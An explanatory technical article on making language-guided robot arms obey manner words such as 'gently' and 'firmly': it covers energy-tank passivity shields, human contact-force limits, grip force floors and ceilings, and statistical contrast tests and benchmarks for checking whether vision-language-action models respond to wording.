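The tank starts with 10 joules and must keep at least 0.5. The shield deducts 1.2 times the added energy from the tank. The jump from 200 to 2,000 newtons per metre adds 9 joules, so it would use 1.2 × 9 = 10.8 joules. Only 9.5 are available, so the shield allows 88% of the jump. Further increases have to wait until damping refills the tank.

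Language still affects the motion inside these limits. In 140 of 144 simulated wiping trials, PaCo-VLA chose the target and wiping style given in the instruction. On a real robot, it inserted a connector in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 for a shielded controller that didn't use language or images.

The shield enforces a rule linking damping to virtual mass, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm stays within its force and torque limits. The rule helps to keep the arm passive, meaning that it doesn't generate energy of its own during contact. When Cao and colleagues fed the shield 1,000 deliberately bad proposals, none broke the rule, compared with 50.5% without the shield's correction. But in 192 simulated connector trials, about 5% of PaCo-VLA's runs failed the safety criteria even though none broke the passivity rule, so they must have exceeded the force or torque limits. Passivity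 limits the exchange of energy, not the peak force, and the force monitor can react only after the force has risen.

The tank is also too large to protect a person. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) bases its energy limit on what a body part can absorb, which is F²/2k. For the chest in the earlier example, that is 1.15 joules, about a ninth of PaCo-VLA's starting budget.

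Even a little energy can be dangerous if the robot delivers it suddenly, so *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) limits power as well. If a policy's command would deliver 20 watts and the limit is 10, the layer halves the command.

### Why grip needs a floor

A force ceiling keeps a robot from crushing an object but can't stop the object from falling, as the lower success rate for "gently" in *Tabero* shows. A lifted object also needs a floor, the grip force below which it slips. This is m(g + a)/μ, where μ here is the friction coefficient and a should be the hardest braking the safety layer might command. If a robot is lowering a glass when someone steps close, and the layer brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the glass needs 25% more grip than it does at rest. A grip set just above the resting value could drop the glass while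 the person is close.

The floor is sometimes higher than the ceiling. If a bottle slips at any grip force below 12 newtons and the ceiling is 10, the formula at the start of this section returns 10, and the robot drops the bottle. For speed, the ceiling should take priority, because stopping is usually safe. For grip, the robot should check before lifting that some force satisfies both limits, and refuse to lift if none does. An emergency stop should halt the arm but keep the fingers closed, unless they are holding part of a person.

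### What the robot should say

When a limit changes what the user asked for, the robot should base its reply on data from the layer that enforces the limit. In BRIDGE, that layer had the capped speed, but the language model never received it. PaCo-VLA records this kind of data, including the values it applied, how far it scaled them down and whether the force monitor intervened.

The robot should also let the user know whether they can do anything about the limit. For example, a user who hears "I can't go faster while you're this close" can step back, and one who hears "I'd drop the bottle if I held it more lightly" can use a tray. The robot only needs to mention corrections that noticeably change the result.

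The user's reply, even "I don't mind", shouldn't change a safety limit, because the limit may protect someone else in the room. If a limit is wrong for a home, a qualified person should change it and retest the robot.

### What contact limits leave out

Contact limits are set to protect people. A force far below the limit for a human chest would flatten a raspberry, so fragile objects need their own, lower limits.

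These limits may not protect frail people. The pain thresholds behind them came from tests on 100 healthy adults, whereas ISO, in its draft of common requirements, expects people of "any age or ability" to use service robots. Zanella and colleagues consider pain a cautious criterion because it normally starts before injury, but someone with very thin skin may be injured before feeling pain. A home robot should probably use lower limits until researchers have tested the kinds of people it will serve.

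Sharp tools are a bigger problem, because the permitted force depends on the area of contact. The chest calculation assumed 1 square centimetre. If the tip of a knife touches 1 square millimetre, the force limit falls from 240 newtons to 2.4, and the highest speed from 0.50 metres per second to 5 millimetres per second. A robot carrying a knife "quickly" therefore has to rely on keeping its distance from people.

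Most of the calculations also concern brief collisions. Zanella and colleagues point out that existing standards barely cover long or repeated contact, which can strain tissue even when no single force is too high. Users are most likely to say "a bit harder" during this kind of contact, for example in a massage or a wash. A robot doing these tasks needs limits on how hard, how long and how often it presses, but the collision formula doesn't limit duration or frequency.

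## Testing whether a robot obeys a manner word

A robot can finish its task and stay within every safety limit while ignoring "gently", so its success rate doesn't show whether it obeyed the word. In *Tabero*, the policy that could only open or close the gripper succeeded about equally often with firm and gentle words, and squeezed almost equally hard with both.

Users' ratings can also fail to show whether a robot obeys a manner word. In the BRIDGE study, people being washed rated a robot that never altered its force about as highly as one that was meant to respond. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes a study of caregiving robots that used similar ratings, asking five people per scenario whether the robot seemed to adapt and whether they felt safe. People can feel safe with a robot that ignores their words, so the safety question, though important, doesn't test whether the robot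 obeys.

### Robots that ignore wording or misread it

The LIBERO benchmark tests robots on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects moved only slightly. A robot can therefore score above 90% by repeating memorised movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by changing one thing at a time. On ten tasks that involved moving a bowl to a plate, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 each succeeded in 97% or 98% of runs with the original instruction and 97% with a reworded one. When the instruction asked for a different task, none succeeded in more than 1% of runs.

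The high score for reworded instructions is weak evidence that the models understood language. When the researchers replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket, along nearly the same path, apparently because it recognised the task from the scene. The models' main failure was not responding when the meaning of an instruction changed. The introduction to *LIBERO-PRO* calls them severely sensitive to paraphrasing, but the paper's own results mostly contradict this.

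In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a larger set of models. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well as with the normal instruction on one group of tasks and much worse only on the longest ones. When the instruction asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

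Rewording the instructions did, however, lower success in these tests by an average of 25 percentage points across ten models, and π0 dropped from 94% to 61%. Models that ignored their instructions completely would not have done worse. Fei and colleagues still describe the models as largely insensitive to language, partly because moving the camera lowered success far more.

Wordings chosen to make a robot fail lower its success rate much more. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) trained a program to write varied instructions that make robots fail. These instructions cut the average success rate of π0 and OpenVLA from 93.33% to 5.85%. Because the program was trained to find failures, this result is closer to a worst case than to what a user would experience.

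A robot may carry out a task when given one instruction but fail when someone rephrases it. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) plausibly explain this by proposing that VLAs respond to language only where training has taught them to. On LIBERO tasks from π0.5's final round of training, convoluted wording lowered success from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, success was about 50% whatever the wording. Small edits could also have large effects on the trained tasks. For example, "fire up the stove" worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time.

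Newer models and add-ons handle ordinary rewording somewhat better. With the method in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 reached 90% on the reworded instructions in *LIBERO-Plus*, compared with 82% for OpenVLA-OFT in 2025. But a new model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scored only 80%, and *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a sharp drop in performance for every model tested when only the wording changed.

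Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues found little variety in the instructions of widely used datasets (*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*), so more varied training instructions should help, though they don't fully solve the problem. Watts and Cui tested a version of π0 trained on rephrased instructions, and removing the word "purple" from a request about an eggplant still cut its success from 69% to 8%.

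Some of the remedies could make robots worse at following manner words. Watts and Cui have a language model rewrite each instruction into wording that the robot handles reliably, which raised π0.5's success rate on its trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. A rewriter like this might raise the success rate by deleting "gently", because the robot handles the plain sentence better. Methods that make a robot treat different wordings alike need a separate check that it still treats "gently" and "firmly" differently.

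### The contrast test

A contrast test repeats a task from the same starting state with only the manner word changed, and compares the measured motion or force. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose the measure.** Decide in advance which action parameter the word should change, and in which part of the task. With a dozen measures to choose from afterwards, one will probably differ by chance.
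2. **Match the starts.** Put the robot and the objects in the same positions for both runs. In a simulator, use the same random seed too.
3. **Change one word.** Give the instruction with "gently" in one run and "firmly" in the other. On a real robot, randomise which comes first, because motors warm up and sensors drift.
4. **Check what the robot received.** *Faster and Better?* (2026), a study of faulty robot benchmarks, recommends inspecting the delivered instruction and the starting scene. In the *VoicePilot* study, some transcripts contained no speed word at all.
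5. **Record everything.** Measure speed, force and distance throughout each run, including the runs that fail.

If the robot ignores the word, each pair is like a coin toss. The chance of ordering at least 15 of 20 pairs correctly is 21,700 / 2²⁰, or about 2%, so a score of 15 is good evidence that the word has an effect. A lower score doesn't show that the word has no effect. The table gives the chance that robots with different abilities would score at least 15.

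| Pairs the robot gets right in the long run | Chance of 15 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

Twenty pairs are enough to detect a strong response but usually not a weak one. A researcher would need about 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting a response in a robot that gets 60% of pairs right. The pairs should also cover different tasks and objects, because 20 repeats with one mug can show only that the robot obeys the word with that mug.

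The more manner words are tested, the more likely a robot is to pass at least one test by luck. If a robot ignores ten manner words and each gets its own 20-pair test, the chance that it passes at least one is about 19%. Watts and Cui point out the same problem in their search for sensitive wordings. They compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 and would expect about 21 significant differences by chance alone.

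Guda, Colomé and Torras (2026), in *Compliance for Free*, ran a contrast test on a real arm, telling it to wipe the left or right mark on a whiteboard "normally" or "firmly". Naming the mark as well as the manner is useful because it can show whether "firmly" sends the robot to the wrong place. Of five policies, only theirs changed its force, from 6.4 newtons for "normally" to 9.1 for "firmly". Their policy had learned from demonstrations on two coupled arms, which record both the arm's path and how stiffly the operator held it.

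If the word had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.023). With five policies tested, the chance of at least one such result is about 11%, though the researchers presumably expected their own policy to respond. On average, the policy pressed harder when told "firmly", by 0.89 standard deviations. But if the forces follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen "firm" wipe would still be lighter than a randomly chosen "normal" one about 26% of the time.

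### Conditions that show what the robot has learned

A robot could pass the basic test for "gently" and "firmly" by memorising one force for each word. Extra test conditions can distinguish memorisation from a more useful ability.

| Condition | Example | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No manner word | "Put the glass on the shelf" | How far each word moves the robot from its usual behaviour |
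| Irrelevant word | "Put the glass on the shelf today" | Whether any extra word changes the motion |
| Unseen synonym | "Delicately", after training on "gently" | Whether the response carries over to words with similar meanings |
| Graded series | "Slightly", "fairly" and "very" gently | Whether the robot has a scale or just a switch |
| Conflicting pair | "Quickly but carefully" | Whether it can adjust two parameters separately |
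| New object | A peach, after training on tins | Whether it adapts the force to the object |
| No change | Any manner word, with the motion held fixed | How often people report a change that didn't happen |

Instructions with no manner word provide a baseline. If the robot uses 30 newtons for "firmly", 4 for "gently" and 30 for no manner word, then only "gently" changes the force. These instructions also show whether the robot detects manner words that aren't there. TempoBridge detected a speed word in 2 of 40 instructions that contained none. Remarks that contain a speed word but aren't requests are a harder test. BRIDGE's prompt gives "I feel fast right now" as an example of a remark to ignore.

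Adding a word can change a VLA's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. In Watts and Cui's tests, adding "purple" raised success by 61 percentage points on one eggplant task and lowered it by 30 on another. If "today" lowers the grip force as much as "gently" does, the robot hasn't learned what "gently" means.

**Unseen synonyms.** When given a new word, a robot should get both the direction and the approximate size of the change right. *Tabero*'s policy failed to do this with "lightly". The test words should also be ones that people interpret similarly, so "carefully" shouldn't be used as a synonym for "slowly".

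**Graded series.** Three grades of "gently" plus a plain instruction can be ranked in 24 orders, so a robot that ignores the words has about a 4% chance of ordering one series correctly. It has a 1.6% chance of ordering at least two out of five series correctly. A robot with only two settings, such as normal and gentle, would produce ties, which should count as errors.

A robot can respond acceptably to conflicting manner words, such as "quickly but carefully", in more than one way, but it is clearly wrong to obey only one of the words or to let them cancel out and move as usual. TempoBridge treats a fast word and a slow word as instructions for successive steps. If it recognised "carefully" as slow, it would presumably pick up a glass quickly and put it down slowly, even if the user wanted both qualities throughout. "Carefully but quickly" would then reverse the speeds. A better response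 might be to speed up in open space and slow down near other objects. Testers can check for this by measuring speed and clearance separately in each part of the path.

**New objects.** When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot made the same grasping movement towards the soup. A robot that repeats movements could also repeat a memorised "gentle" force on an object that needs a different one. Testers should include objects that look alike but differ in weight, such as a full carton and an empty one. They should also test each new object with the same instruction minus the manner word. Otherwise, if the robot drops the object, they can't tell whether the word or the unfamiliar object was the cause.

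### What present scores hide

TempoBridge's main speed score counts only successful runs. Lee and colleagues also report a joint score for all runs, which is lower. Other researchers should report a joint score too, because a policy that drops half its objects when told "gently" could still get a perfect score if only successful runs count.

Leaving out failures can even create an effect that isn't there. Suppose a robot always grips light objects with 4 newtons and heavy ones with 20. In ten runs with each kind and no manner word, it succeeds every time, with an average grip of 12 newtons. Now suppose that adding "gently" doesn't change its grip but makes it fail in half the runs with heavy objects. The average over successful runs is then (10 × 4 + 5 × 20) / 15 = 9.3 newtons. The robot seems to have become 22% gentler, although every grip was the same as before. Comparing matched pairs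 avoids this error, but only a count of all runs shows that adding the word made the robot fail more often.

Checking only whether a robot moves faster for "quickly" than for "slowly" doesn't measure the size of the difference. A robot that moves at 0.301 metres per second for "quickly" and 0.300 for "slowly" has the order right, but no user would notice the difference. Researchers should also report the ratio between the two speeds and how much it varies across tasks. Even with TempoBridge's median ratio of 1.58, the speed could hardly change in some tasks and change too much in others.

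The part of the motion that researchers measure can also affect the result. Lee and colleagues drop the first and last quarters of the speed readings in each step to reduce edge effects. This is sensible for comparing travelling speeds, but in "gently put the glass on the shelf" the glass lands during the last quarter, so the same procedure would discard the most important readings. *Tacinf* averages grip force only over periods when the object isn't slipping, so that average alone can't show that a gentle grip is too weak.

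A robot can also seem gentle by one measure of force and rough by another. In *Tabero*, "lightly" produced a weaker average grip than "forcefully", but the fingers pushed or dragged the object with a higher peak force. That peak was 7.6 newtons for "lightly", 6.9 for "firmly" and "tightly", and 6.3 for "forcefully". For a fragile object, a tester should report the peaks of both the grip force and the pushing or dragging force, because a single knock can break it.

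Scoring a robot against an existing demonstration can penalise it for obeying a manner word. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) scores its models' predictions against the original recording even when the instruction has changed. The paper acknowledges that this comparison shows that language influences the movement, but not whether the influence is appropriate. If the recording shows an object being placed at ordinary speed, a robot that slows down for "slowly" will match it less well than one that ignores the word. A fair score would compare the movement with a slow target or a range of acceptable speeds.

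### Checking against human judgement

Only people can judge which speeds and forces are acceptable. Someone could watch two motions without knowing the instructions and pick the quicker one, which would show whether the measured difference is noticeable. Both motions could still be too slow, so the person should then be told the word and the task and rate each motion separately, for example as "too slow", "about right" or "too quick" for carrying soup.

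Some pairs should contain two identical motions. If people often report a difference between them, their other answers are less reliable. The no-change condition provides the same check in a live test, and ratings of a working robot mean little without it.

Video is adequate for judging speed and clearance but not force. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess videos of robots, with a prompt to look for visible signs of force, such as wobbling, slipping or squeezing, and not to infer numerical values. That restriction is sensible for human viewers too. People who will be washed or massaged by a robot have to feel the force, within safety limits, to judge it. When a robot grips a peach, bruising a day later would measure gentleness better than anyone's opinion.

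The study also needs enough people. If four out of five participants accept a robot's "gently", the share of all users who would accept it could plausibly be from 38% to 96%. With 24 out of 30, the range narrows to about 63% to 90%. Repeating trials with the same five people wouldn't help much, because the results would mostly show what those five want. The participants should resemble the robot's future users, so students can't stand in for frail patients.

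With these answers, researchers could score a robot by the share of all runs in which it completes the task and the user finds the manner about right. If a robot completes 80 of 100 "gently" runs and users accept the force in 60 of those 80, its score is 60%. Counting only the completed runs would give 75%.

Even an ideal robot wouldn't match people's judgments 100% of the time, because people disagree with each other. Suppose two randomly chosen people agree on which of two motions is gentler 80% of the time, and the majority is the same size for every pair of motions. About 89% of people must then be in the majority, since 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.8. A robot that always went with the majority would match a randomly chosen person about 89% of the time, and it could do better only by learning what each user means.
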